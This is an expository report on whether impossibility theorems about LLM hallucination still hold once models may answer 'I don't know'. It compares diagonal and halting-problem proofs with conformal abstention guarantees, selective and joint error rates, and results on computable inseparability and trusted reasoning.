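# Do impossibility theorems about model errors matter once systems are allowed to abstain?

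## What is the apparent conflict between the two kinds of theorem?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes a text, such as a question, and produces a continuation, such as an answer. Some answers are fluent, specific and false, and researchers call these hallucinations. Developers have found many ways to make them rarer, but theorems appear to contradict each other on whether any method could eliminate them, or at least keep them below a fixed limit.

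*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a model as a mathematical function from questions to answers and proves that no such function can match every possible pattern of correct answers. It concludes from this that "hallucination of LLMs cannot be eliminated in the real world", whatever the model's architecture, training procedure or prompt. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025), which summarizes a research paper for general readers, takes the opposite view. It lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception, and OpenAI replies: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain."

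The paper behind that summary, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), can be cited for both verdicts. It proves that base models, meaning models fresh from their first training on a large body of text, must make errors at a certain rate, but it also states that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Many readers took away only the first point. Computerworld ran the headline "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws", and a university library's guide, *hallucinations are inherent to ai*, cites the paper and the headline in telling students that hallucinations are inevitable. Earlier impossibility proofs had already reached Wikipedia and the press, as *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) records. The version of the OpenAI paper that appeared in Nature, *Evaluating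 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), again denies that hallucination is "an inherent LLM deficiency".

Most of the contradiction disappears once we specify how each kind of theorem counts "I don't know" and whether it is about at least one question or typical questions.

### Three outputs and three rates

For a question with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. An abstention is an explicit output such as "I don't know", and it does not count as an error. A hallucination is then a definite answer that is wrong. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) uses the same convention for yes-or-no questions.

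Xu and colleagues use a stricter formal definition, in which each question has exactly one correct output and any other output fails. "I don't know" therefore fails too, unless it is the correct output. In this report, "forced answering" means a rule like this, which requires a definite answer to every question and counts abstaining as failure.

Suppose that a system receives 1,000 questions. It answers 600 of them, 570 correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on the other 400. Three rates describe its performance:

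- The **answer rate** is the share of questions that the system answers: 600 of 1,000, or 60%.
- The **joint error rate** is the share of all questions that it answers and gets wrong: 30 of 1,000, or 3%.
- The **selective error rate** is the share of answered questions that it gets wrong: 30 of 600, or 5%.

The joint error rate is always the product of the other two (0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03). Suppose the same system also answers the remaining 400 questions and gets a quarter of them right. The table compares these two policies with a third, under which the system never answers.

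| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Answer rate | Joint error rate | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains at low confidence | 570 | 30 | 400 | 60% | 3% | 5% |
| Forced to answer | 670 | 330 | 0 | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | undefined |

The two error rates are equal when a system must answer every question, but they can differ once it may abstain, so a guarantee on one is not the same as a guarantee on the other. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) bounds the joint rate, which is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) bounds the selective rate, which is the share of given answers that are wrong and the rate that matters to someone reading an answer.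 A 5% limit on the joint rate permits 50 wrong answers in 1,000 questions, so if the system answers only 100 of them, half of its answers could be wrong. A 5% limit on the selective rate would permit 5 wrong answers among those 100.

The joint error rate can also improve when the system gets no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If the system in the first row abstains at random on half of the questions it would have answered, it gives on average 285 right answers and 15 wrong ones. The joint error rate halves to 1.5%, while the selective error rate stays at 5%.

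Published figures need the same care. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI gives an error rate of 75% for its older model o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. These are joint rates, measured over all questions. The older model abstained on 1% of the questions and the newer one on 52%, so their selective error rates, measured only over the questions they answered, are about 76% and 54%. Most of the newer model's improvement came from answering less. With the older model's selective error rate, answering only 48% of the questions would have lowered the joint rate to about 36%.

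### The system that always abstains

Always abstaining, the policy in the last row of the table, eliminates hallucination but makes a model useless. Nobody in this literature disputes this. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that the policy has zero loss by their measure. Even Xu and colleagues concede in their discussion of practical implications: "If an LLM never answers, then it will never hallucinate." They explain there that their claim is about useful models, which may refuse any number of questions but must eventually answer one from outside their training data.

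A system that always abstains trivially satisfies every limit on errors. An impossibility theorem therefore cannot hold for systems that are free to abstain unless it also requires them to give some answers. For the same reason, a guarantee that limits errors is worth little unless it is stated with an answer rate. The hard question is how much a system can answer while still avoiding errors.

Researchers have built that question into their problem statements. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues look for the policy that abstains least while keeping the joint error rate under a chosen limit. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), an earlier paper on image classifiers, the best system answers most often while keeping its selective error rate within bounds. Imamura sets the stricter requirement that the system never be wrong, and asks on which sets of questions it can still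 be guaranteed to give a definite answer.

A system can avoid hallucinating without refusing every question or knowing every answer. Kalai and colleagues describe one that consists of a database of question-answer pairs and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for any question that neither can answer. This example refutes the claim that every system must hallucinate, but it is much weaker as evidence about chatbots, since people ask them questions that no one has listed in advance. It also does not contradict Xu and colleagues, whose theorem concerns general problem solvers and, they state, does not apply to models that draw on outside knowledge such as databases.

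Always abstaining can be a competitive strategy. Kalai and colleagues put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and told them how the test would treat errors and abstentions. When the scoring was equivalent to one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and a loss of either three or nine points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have beaten them.

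### Some question or the average question

Even if a system answers a fair share of questions, the two kinds of theorem still differ in what they quantify over, that is, in where "every" and "some" appear.

The impossibility proofs are about computable functions. A function is computable if some program works it out, and it is total if the program halts with an output on every input. Xu and colleagues treat trained language models as total computable functions, and so does Imamura in the main case of his analysis. A program that runs forever on a hard question has not abstained in this sense, because it has produced no output at all. The central theorem of Xu and colleagues then has this form:

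> For every system there is a computable pattern of correct answers such that, however many examples of the pattern the system trains on, it still gets some question wrong.

The proof starts with a system and then uses a diagonal argument to construct a pattern in which the correct answer differs from the system's output. Xu and colleagues call such a pattern a formal world. Similarly, a program that has seen the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 might predict 10, but some rules fit all four numbers and continue with 11. The program is wrong in a world governed by one of those rules. The theorem does not imply that the actual world defeats a given model in this way.

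Some impossibility results make the stronger claim that a single problem defeats every system. The classic example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Imamura points out that, by Church and Turing's work in the 1930s, any computable system that must answer yes or no to every question of this type gets at least one wrong. This problem is a real one, and it is fixed in advance. But the result is still a worst-case one, because a single wrong answer among infinitely many inputs is enough to make it true, even if no user ever types that input.

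The guarantees have a different shape:

> For every system and every source of questions, the probability that the system answers the next question and gets it wrong is at most α.

The developer chooses the limit α, say 3%. To meet it, the developer gives each of the model's answers a confidence score and has the system abstain whenever the score falls below a threshold. The threshold comes from a calibration set, which contains questions with known correct answers that were not used in training. The developer checks how often the system would have been wrong on these questions at each threshold, and picks one that keeps errors low enough, with a small margin for chance calculated using conformal prediction, a branch of statistics. The argument holds even for a poor model, which needs a higher threshold and so abstains more, or in the extreme case always.

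The argument does need a link between the calibration questions and future questions. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration questions and the new question would not change their joint probability. Names drawn from a well-shaken hat are exchangeable but not independent, since a name that has been drawn cannot be drawn again. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that, under exchangeability, the new question's score is equally likely to fall at any position among the calibration scores. With 99 calibration questions and no ties, the new question has a one in 100 chance of receiving the lowest score. A developer who calibrates on pub-quiz trivia and then opens the system to legal questions has no reason to expect exchangeability to hold.

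Both theorems can be true of the same system. In the example of 1,000 questions, the 30 wrong answers are consistent with a theorem that some answer must be wrong and with a guarantee that the error rate is at most 3%. Imamura states that his theorem concerns the worst case and does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate. A guarantee on the average error rate, in turn, gives no assurance about any particular question, and all 30 errors might concern the same subject.

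### Two words with more than one meaning

Part of the apparent conflict comes from vocabulary, because the two literatures use "coverage" and "calibrated" in incompatible senses.

In selective prediction, where models may decline to answer, coverage is the share of inputs that a model answers. In conformal prediction, where a model may respond with a set of candidate answers, coverage is the probability that this set contains the correct answer, on average over test questions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the word in this second sense. A system that always abstains has 0% coverage in the first sense, while a system that always returns every possible answer is just as uninformative but has 100% coverage in the second. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) involves both quantities, since one threshold determines which inputs to accept and another determines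 the size of the prediction set. Imamura uses the word in a third sense, in which a system covers a set of questions if it gives a definite answer to every one. Calling the first quantity "answer rate" and keeping "coverage" for prediction sets avoids the confusion.

The word "calibrated" is more confusing because it appears in theorems on both sides. In the older sense, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) adapted this idea to programs that generate text. They proved that a model that meets their condition must hallucinate at a certain rate on facts that its training data do not settle. This impossibility result is about rates, so it does not fit the worst-case pattern, and it applies only to models that meet the condition. Kalai and colleagues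 accept the consequence in their Nature article, where they write that models whose later training has succeeded "should be poorly calibrated".

In the guarantee literature, to calibrate means to set a threshold using a calibration set. This can be done even for a model that is poorly calibrated in the other sense, with stated probabilities that are badly off. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in both senses. It tunes abstention thresholds for three models on a held-out calibration set, and it describes the uncertainty scores of one model, Gemma-3-4B, as poorly calibrated. The method still ran on that model, which abstained more.

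## What do the proofs that language models must err actually show?

The best-known of these proofs, by Xu and colleagues, uses no facts about neural networks, so it applies to every architecture. For the same reason, its conclusion depends almost entirely on its definitions of a question, a right answer and a hallucination.

### The formal world

Xu and colleagues list all finite strings of text as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and treat each one as a question. A formal world pairs each question s with its one correct output, f(s), where f is a computable function called the ground truth. In one of their examples, the correct output for "Is shark a fish or mammal?" is "Fish.", so a model that replied "A shark is a fish" would be wrong.

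A model learns about its world only from such pairs, which it receives one at a time. Write hᵢ for the model after i pairs, and call each of these versions a state of the model. Training may use any finite number of pairs and take any finite time, which is more than a real developer could offer. The definition of hallucination is then:

> A model h hallucinates with respect to f if, for every i, there is a string s such that hᵢ(s) ≠ f(s).

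This allows a model to make any finite number of mistakes during training, provided that it eventually reaches one perfect state. But a single mismatch among infinitely many strings disqualifies a state from being perfect, even if that mismatch is an "I don't know".

### Building a world in which every listed model fails

Theorem 1 states that for any list of models that a program could generate, there is a single computable f with respect to which every model on the list hallucinates. Each model has infinitely many states, so the proof first combines all the states of all the models into one list. It then takes the output of state 0 on question 0, state 1 on question 1, and so on, and defines the correct output for each question as something different.

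Any computable rule for choosing a different output works. The rule in the example below adds one to the state's answer if it is a number, and otherwise makes 0 the correct output. Bold type marks the diagonal.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | **4** | 8 | 0 |
| State 1 | 5 | **7** | 0 |
| State 2 | 5 | 8 | **I don't know** |
| Correct output, Theorem 1 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
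| Correct output, Theorem 2 | 5 | 9 | 1 |

In the world of Theorem 1, state 0 fails only on question 0, and state 1 only on question 1. State 2 answers questions 0 and 1 correctly and abstains on question 2, which the definition also counts as a failure. If abstentions do not count as errors, the construction does not show that state 2 errs, because state 2 gives no answer to question 2 that could differ from the number the rule assigns.

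In Theorem 2, Xu and colleagues strengthen the result from one guaranteed error to infinitely many. The correct output on question i must now differ from the outputs of all states up to and including state i. In the table, the rule now adds one to the largest number that any of those states gives. State k is then wrong on question k and on every later question. But the theorem doesn't limit how large k may be for a given model, and the guaranteed errors might all occur on strings that no one will ever type. How often users would encounter these errors is a question about probabilities, which *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* addresses.

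### From a list of models to any model

All current language models run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A program can list all functions of this kind, so by Theorem 1 there is a single world in which every polynomial-time model errs, including any built in the future. However, this world's ground truth takes longer than polynomial time to compute.

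Xu and colleagues illustrate such slow problems with the task of listing all 2ⁿ strings of length n that can be made from two letters. In their tests, run between December 2023 and May 2024, all five models failed at length 7. This is weak support for the theorem, which concerns what happens as n grows without limit. The full answer at length 7 has only 128 strings, or 896 characters, and a few lines of code would produce it, so the models failed for reasons the theorem does not cover.

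The same method cannot cover all computable models at once, because no program can list them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal proof but wrongly infers that a computable list exists because the set of computable models is countable. If such a list existed, f would also be computable. As a total computable function, f would count as a model and appear on the list, so it would have to differ from itself.

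Xu and colleagues avoid the problem in their Theorem 3 by applying the earlier theorems to a list containing just one model, which can be any computable model. The result therefore covers every computable model, but the world in which a model must err is now constructed separately for each one.

### Testing the premises

The proof chooses the correct outputs after the model's outputs are fixed, so that the two differ. The chemical symbol for gold doesn't depend on what a model outputs, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an error there. However, someone could create a question whose answer does depend on the model's output. If a model has fixed weights and no randomness, a program can prompt it to predict what the program will print, then print something else. The question has a correct answer, but any specific answer the model gives will be wrong. "I don't know" will not be wrong, because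 it makes no claim about what the program prints.

**The world could be any computable one.** Xu and colleagues justify applying their theorems to real systems by saying that the formal world is part of the real world. But the particular f in the proof need not be a pattern that people ask about. Their appendix shows that if a program can list the candidate worlds, some model can learn any world on the list perfectly from finitely many examples. The model can answer according to the first world on the list that fits every example so far, because the examples eventually rule out every wrong candidate listed before the true one. Such a model could be far too slow to run, but its existence shows that the impossibility comes from demanding success in every computable world.

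Theorem 3 assumes that the model learns only from input-output pairs, so it does not cover models that use outside knowledge. If a model looks up f(s), its output changes with f, and the proof has no fixed output to contradict. This exemption fits badly with the claim by Xu and colleagues that hallucination cannot be eliminated in the real world, since they also mention that ChatGPT already used search engines and calculators. But outside knowledge helps only where it contains the answer, and they call it an open problem whether the approach scales to real-world tasks.

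**Abstaining counts as failure.** Theorem 4 shows most clearly how this premise works. It covers a special case in which the world is an ordering of strings, like a ranking of films. The model first learns how the first 2n strings compare with one another. It must then say whether one string comes before another when neither appeared in training. Whichever answer the model gives, yes or no, the proof defines the ordering to make it wrong. Either order of the two strings is consistent with everything the model has learned, so "I don't know" is the only justified response, but the proof has no case for it.

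In the experiment that accompanies this theorem, Xu and colleagues relaxed the premise. They told the models to reply "unknown" when they did not know the answer, and they counted it as a success if a model replied "unknown" to every question about strings missing from the examples. All five models still failed. They tended to contradict themselves, for instance by replying "unknown" to one comparison and "true" to its reverse. No theorem made this failure unavoidable, since a program that always prints "unknown" would have passed that part of the test.

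The same premise limits the corollary that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating, which people might cite against self-checking. The corollary rules out a check that corrects every wrong answer, but not one that replaces wrong answers with "I don't know", because the formal definition still counts that reply as a mismatch.

### What if the model refuses first and answers later?

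Xu and colleagues discuss refusal in a side note. They apply the diagonal technique to any answer a model gives to a question outside its training data, no matter how many questions it has already refused, and conclude that the model "will hallucinate in some formal world".

The argument is the same as for the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. For any new answer, some rule fits all the training examples and makes that answer wrong, but that rule need not hold in the actual world. The argument would apply equally to a schoolchild working out a sum that was not in the textbook.

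The note implies that training pairs alone can never guarantee a correct answer to a new question in every computable world. A system that had to be right in all the worlds that fit its training data could only repeat what it had seen. Any stronger guarantee needs an assumption about the world or about where the questions come from. The statistical guarantees assume exchangeability.

### Proofs from the halting problem

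A second group of proofs starts from problems that no program can solve in every case. Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, combine several such results with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. They conclude that every stage of a language model's work, from compiling the training data to generating text, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* says that they reduce an example of hallucination to the halting problem, and that this too is essentially a diagonal argument.

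*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives a version of the reduction. Suppose a model classifies every program as halting or not halting, and is wrong about only finitely many. A programmer could put the correct answers for those programs in a lookup table and use the model for the rest. The combination would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

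If the model can abstain, the argument shows only that there are infinitely many programs for which it gives no correct answer, and it may abstain on all of them. For example, a system could run each program for a million steps, say "halts" if the program has stopped by then, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would answer infinitely many questions and never be wrong, although there are limits to how far any computable system could extend its answers without risking an error.

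The papers in this group tend to treat refusal as another form of failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* says that the model is "forced to guess or refuse" and that hallucination follows in either case. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* distinguishes the two outcomes: "refusing to answer reveals incompleteness, while attempting an answer inevitably leads to hallucination". The first half is correct, but the second is too strong for any single program, since a guess may be right. A survey, *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), argues that some propositions will always be undecidable and that hallucinations must result, but this follows only if the model has to take a side on them.

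Whether a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining depends on how hallucination is defined. Banerjee and colleagues, who argue that hallucination is inevitable, count incomplete answers, such as one that names a single cause of the First World War and omits the others. By that definition "I don't know" would also count, because it leaves out even more. If a hallucination is instead a definite answer that is wrong, undecidability alone does not force a model to produce one.

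### Karpowicz's conflicting requirements

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks inside the model instead. The paper treats the model's components, such as its attention heads, as bidders in an auction who each hold some knowledge and compete to shape the answer. It sets four requirements:

- No component gains by misreporting what it knows.
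- The credits and charges assigned to the components sum to zero, which stands for not manufacturing confidence.
- Every component with relevant knowledge has reason to take part.
- The response is the best that the available knowledge supports.

By the first theorem, these requirements conflict when the components contest a fact, which roughly means that they all hold it and each one's report changes the value of the others' reports. Requiring truthful reports and the best response fixes each component's payment, except for a part that does not depend on its own report. When a fact is contested, the total of the payments includes a term that depends jointly on all the reports. The adjustable parts cannot cancel that term, so the payments do not balance.

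A second theorem concerns components that state probabilities. Suppose two equally weighted components assign probabilities of 20% and 80%, which average 50%, to the word that actually comes next. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, −ln p, the components' average penalty is 0.916, while the penalty for the averaged forecast is 0.693. Karpowicz interprets the difference of 0.223 as excess confidence created by the averaging. The difference is zero if the components assign that word the same probability.

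A third theorem shows that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, always have a positive gap under the chosen accounting rule. In a toy transformer that correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox", the gap is 5.563. The gap is a weak indicator of hallucination, because dividing the same model into components differently changes it without changing any output.

The latest version of the paper calls the obstructions conditional and states that the first theorem "asserts nothing unconditional about every LLM or every query". It adds that an output with excess confidence need not be false.

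These premises still apply when a model abstains, because they concern how its components combine, not what it finally says. The gap in the transformer theorem would be positive even when the model said "I don't know". But abstaining does avoid a false answer. Karpowicz gives the example of a model that knows two countries held trade talks but not how the talks ended. It could invent a 15% cut in tariffs, or say that it has no information, which is truthful but withholds what it knows. It could also report the talks and admit that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz's only criticism of this last response is that users may find it irritating and unsatisfying.

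## How much can a system answer if it must never be wrong?

Most of the proofs above show only that a system must either err or fail to answer, so they don't rule out a system that never errs but sometimes says "I don't know". Three papers let a system abstain without limit but require every definite answer to be right. Each describes questions that such a system must leave unanswered, even though someone with more time or a different vantage point could find the correct answers.

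### Sets that no program can separate

Imamura studies questions of the form "Is x in this set?", where x is a number. Since numbers can encode text, x can also stand for a mathematical sentence or a program.

If two sets A and B have no members in common, a third set separates A from B when it contains all of A and nothing from B. It may also contain anything that is in neither. For example, the even numbers separate the multiples of 10 from the numbers that end in 7. A and B are **computably inseparable** if no program that always halts can decide membership in any set that separates them.

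Now suppose that a system answers Yes to every question about a member of A and No to every question about a member of B. Collect everything to which it answers Yes. The collection contains all of A and nothing from B, so it separates them. If the system always halts, a program can decide what belongs to the collection by running the system and looking at its answer. A and B are then not computably inseparable, which gives the theorem:

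> If A and B are computably inseparable, no total computable system can answer every question about their members correctly.

The theorem holds whatever the system does outside A and B, even if it abstains on everything there or answers wrongly. Imamura presents the result as an immediate consequence of classical results and claims no new computability theorem.

### Provable and refutable sentences

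The classic example of such a pair comes from mathematical logic. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference that a program can check, such as the Peano axioms for arithmetic. For a given theory, let A be the set of sentences it proves and B the set of sentences it refutes, meaning that it proves their negations. If the theory is consistent, no sentence is in both sets. If it also includes enough arithmetic, Gödel's and Rosser's incompleteness theorems show that some sentences are in neither.

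To see why no program separates A from B, take any program F that always halts with Yes, No or "I don't know". Gödel's technique for self-reference produces a sentence G that is equivalent, within the theory, to "F does not answer Yes to G". The theory can verify any finished computation step by step, so it can prove what F answers to G. There are three cases:

- F answers Yes. The theory proves this and therefore refutes G, so F has said Yes to a refutable sentence.
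- F answers No. The theory proves that F did not answer Yes and therefore proves G, so F has said No to a provable sentence.
- F answers "I don't know". The theory again proves that F did not answer Yes and therefore proves G. F has made no error, but it has missed a provable sentence.

In the third case, F's abstention makes G provable. The diagonal argument of Xu and colleagues had no such case, because an abstention gave the proof nothing to contradict.

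### What a time limit costs

A simple program can almost do this impossible task. It goes through all possible proofs in order of length, looking for a proof of either the sentence or its negation. It answers Yes if it finds the first and No if it finds the second. This program is never wrong about what the theory proves, and it eventually answers every question about A and B. But if the theory leaves a sentence undecided, the program runs forever, and the user can't tell whether an answer is coming.

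The obvious fix is to add a time limit, after which the program answers "I don't know". The program now always halts, so the theorem applies to it. Since it still makes no errors, it must answer "I don't know" for some sentences that the theory can prove or refute. A longer limit lets it answer some of these, but never all, even if the limit grows with the length of the sentence by any computable rule. So no computable function of a provable sentence's length gives an upper bound on the length of its shortest proof. The same limitation applies to a language model that always halts and answers only when a proof checker has accepted its proof.

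Imamura also asks whether a system could avoid this limit by running forever instead of abstaining. It can for the provable and refutable sentences, as the unlimited search shows. But a program could list some harder pairs of sets only if it had access to a solution to the halting problem, and for some of these pairs, even a system that may run forever cannot answer every question correctly.

The theorem's standard is an answer for every provable sentence, including those whose shortest proof is too long for anyone to write down. A system could still answer every sentence that has a proof of up to a million symbols, though searching through all candidates of that length would be hopelessly slow. The proof of G is easier to find, because it is essentially a record of F's own computation and someone with somewhat more time than F could produce it, but few people would want to know whether G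 is provable except to test F.

The obstacle also depends on the theory. Presburger arithmetic, which covers the whole numbers with addition but not multiplication, is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine which sentences are provable. Tarski showed the same for the theory of real closed fields, which covers the algebra of the real numbers and much of elementary geometry. A system could in principle answer every question in these theories and never be wrong. Imamura adds that we can't infer from this whether a deployed language model will do so.

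### One problem in many phrasings

A system may also solve a set of problems perfectly but lose that ability when people can phrase them differently. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) call this the consistent reasoning paradox in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*. They say a system reasons consistently if, whenever it answers one phrasing of a problem correctly, it also answers each equivalent phrasing correctly, or at least abstains.

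In one example, a patient needs a fixed total dose from two treatments in the shortest possible time. In the formal version, the dose is 0.2 and whichever treatment is faster delivers 1/2 per unit of time, so the best plan uses that treatment for 0.4 units of time and the other not at all. If both treatments deliver 1/2, any way of dividing the 0.4 units between them is equally good. A plan counts as correct if it is within 0.1 of a best plan, so no single compromise between the two treatments is correct in every case.

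Each "phrasing" describes the two rates by a pair of computer programs that calculate them to any requested precision, not by a paraphrase in ordinary English. Two phrasings are equivalent if their programs calculate the same rates, just as 0.999… and 1.000… are the same number. A system can read the code, run it, and compare the rates to more and more digits. This will eventually reveal any difference between the rates, but no finite number of digits can prove that they are equal.

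Part I of the paradox shows that if we choose one phrasing for each problem, some program answers all the chosen phrasings correctly. Only one problem in the collection is a tie, so a programmer can store the text of its chosen phrasing together with a correct answer. For every other input, the program compares digits. It never gives a wrong answer, but it runs forever on any other phrasing of the tie.

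Part II shows that any system that answers every phrasing is wrong infinitely often. The proof constructs a phrasing that contains a copy of the system. The phrasing's two programs start by giving 1/2 for both rates while they run the system on this same phrasing. If the system recommends treatment 2 after t steps, the programs from then on give the second rate as 1/2 − 4⁻ᵗ, which makes treatment 2 the slower one. This change is small enough to agree with all the approximations already given. If the system recommends anything else, the programs lower the first rate instead, which makes treatment 2 the right answer.

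The same construction works against a system that abstains. "I don't know" counts as recommending something else, so the programs lower the first rate. The question then has a single best plan, and the system has failed to answer it. In Imamura's terms, the phrasings in which treatment 1 is faster are computably inseparable from those in which treatment 2 is faster.

According to Bastounis and colleagues, such a question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the system's own code if the system is written in MATLAB. For a large language model, whose weights count as part of the program, that could mean pasting many gigabytes into the prompt. They argue that the question needs only the part of the code that handles arithmetic, though in a neural network it is unclear which part that would be. They also argue that a system with human-like intelligence cannot refuse long questions, since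 a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of 000…01 however long the number is. But a person given the two programs would do no better than the system, and would also have to give up at some point.

The guaranteed error can also make almost no practical difference. If t is only 10, the two rates differ by less than one millionth, and choosing the slower treatment lengthens the session by less than one part in 500,000. The difference is smaller still for larger t. The theorem counts this as a full error because it measures the distance between the recommended plan and the best plan, not the time the patient loses.

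### Why a second program cannot catch every error

Part III of the paradox concerns programs that check the answers of a system that must sometimes be wrong. It shows that any such checker that always halts also makes infinitely many mistakes, even if it has a correct solution to each problem.

Detecting the errors is in one sense harder than solving the original problems, because a problem can have more than one correct solution. Suppose the system recommends treatment 2, and the checker learns that treatment 1 is a correct choice. If treatment 1 is faster, the system was wrong, but if the rates are equal, it was right. The checker would have to determine whether the two rates are exactly equal, which no program can do for every phrasing.

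Randomness does not help either. A checker that tosses a fair coin is right with probability 1/2 on every phrasing, and no randomised checker can exceed 1/2 on all of them. If one could, an ordinary program could simulate it on all possible sequences of coin tosses, using longer and longer sequences until one verdict accounted for more than half of the total probability. That verdict would always be right, so the program would be a perfect checker, which cannot exist.

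Bastounis and colleagues prove that no checker can be right with probability above 1/2 on every phrasing, but their theorem permits one that is nearly always right on the phrasings people use. For example, a checker could calculate both rates to a thousand decimal places and treat them as equal if it found no difference. It would be wrong only about rates that differ by almost nothing. They therefore claim more than they prove when they conclude that an AI with human-level abilities "cannot be 'almost sure'" and is either certain or no better than a coin toss.

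Part IV concerns explanations. A system may give a correct answer that ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, cannot prove correct, assuming that ZFC does not prove certain kinds of false statement. Such a case must exist among the phrasings of the tie. If ZFC could prove every tie to be a tie, a program could search for a proof while comparing digits, and one of the two methods would always succeed, which is impossible.

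### Deciding when to give up

The remedy in Part V is a system that takes a time budget along with the question. Bastounis and colleagues call the budget a "giving up" parameter. The system compares the two rates to more and more digits until the budget runs out. If it finds a difference, it names the faster treatment and can prove its answer is right. Otherwise it says "I don't know". It is never wrong, and for every phrasing with unequal rates, a large enough budget produces an answer.

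The system abstains on a tie under every budget, even though a tie is the only problem for which either treatment would be correct. It abstains because it cannot distinguish a tie from a difference that has not shown up yet.

No cleverer design can avoid the budget. A system without one that answered every phrasing with unequal rates, and abstained on every tie, would be deciding whether two rates are exactly equal. Bastounis and colleagues express this through an "I don't know" function, which assigns 1 to questions that the system answers under some budget and 0 to those on which it always abstains. They prove that a never-wrong system with a given function of this kind exists exactly when two conditions hold:

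- A program can confirm every 1 in a finite time, though it may never be able to confirm a 0.
- Some program answers all the questions marked 1 correctly.

For a system without a budget, the first condition is stricter because a program must also be able to compute the 0s. A user of the budgeted system therefore learns from an answer that the question was answerable, but learns much less from an abstention. If the system still says "I don't know" after ten minutes, it might answer given one more minute, or it might never answer.

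Bastounis and colleagues suggest attaching such a system to a chatbot, which would call it when a prompt indicates that the question belongs to the class the system handles, much as chatbots can send sums to a calculator. The chatbot would then be reliable on that class, and developers could add more classes one at a time.

Language models usually abstain when some measure of their confidence is low. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes this from the formal "I don't know" function and notes that Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the two are equivalent. A confidence threshold, unlike the formal function, lets some wrong answers through. Ravikumar also does not claim that current models reason consistently in the sense the theorem requires.

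### A program that no accurate system can certify

The third result compares the system with the people who rely on it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, define three properties:

- A system is **accurate** if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain.
- A group of people **trusts** it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It is a **human-level reasoning system** if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

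They prove that no system can have all three. In the simplest version, a system called A takes a program and answers "halts", "does not halt" or "I don't know". A itself always halts and uses no randomness. Now write the following program:

1. Ask A whether this program halts.
2. If A answers "halts", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

| A's answer | What the program does | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
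| "halts" | Loops forever | Wrong |
| "does not halt" | Stops | Wrong |
| "I don't know" | Stops | Not wrong, but no answer |

If A is accurate, it must abstain, and the program then halts. Anyone who trusts A can use the table to prove that the program halts. A cannot give that answer itself, because doing so would make the answer false.

This version hardly requires trust, since anyone can run the program and watch it stop. Trust matters more in the general version, which also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever. In that version, the program receives another program P and a supposed record of A examining P. If the record is genuine and shows A certifying that P halts on every input, the program runs P on the same two inputs and returns an altered version of P's output. Otherwise it returns 0.

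If A is accurate, every P that it certifies does halt, so the new program halts on every input. Nobody could establish this by running the program, because there are infinitely many inputs. But if A certified the new program, someone could feed the program its own text and the record of that certification. The program would then have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. A therefore has zero probability of certifying it.

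A further version shows that the difficulty also arises in finite problems. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that, if A is accurate, does not halt within T steps. The proof of this is short and does not get longer as T grows, yet A must abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. They restate this as a question about whether a route exists between two points in a finite network, and extend the halting result to other properties of programs, such as whether a program ever enters a harmful state.

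Each of these constructions starts from a particular system A, as Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues does. A different system could certify the program that defeats A, including a successor that a developer trains to do so. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge this and reply that the successor would have a new blind spot. Imamura's result is stronger in this respect because it fixes one pair of sets in advance for all systems.

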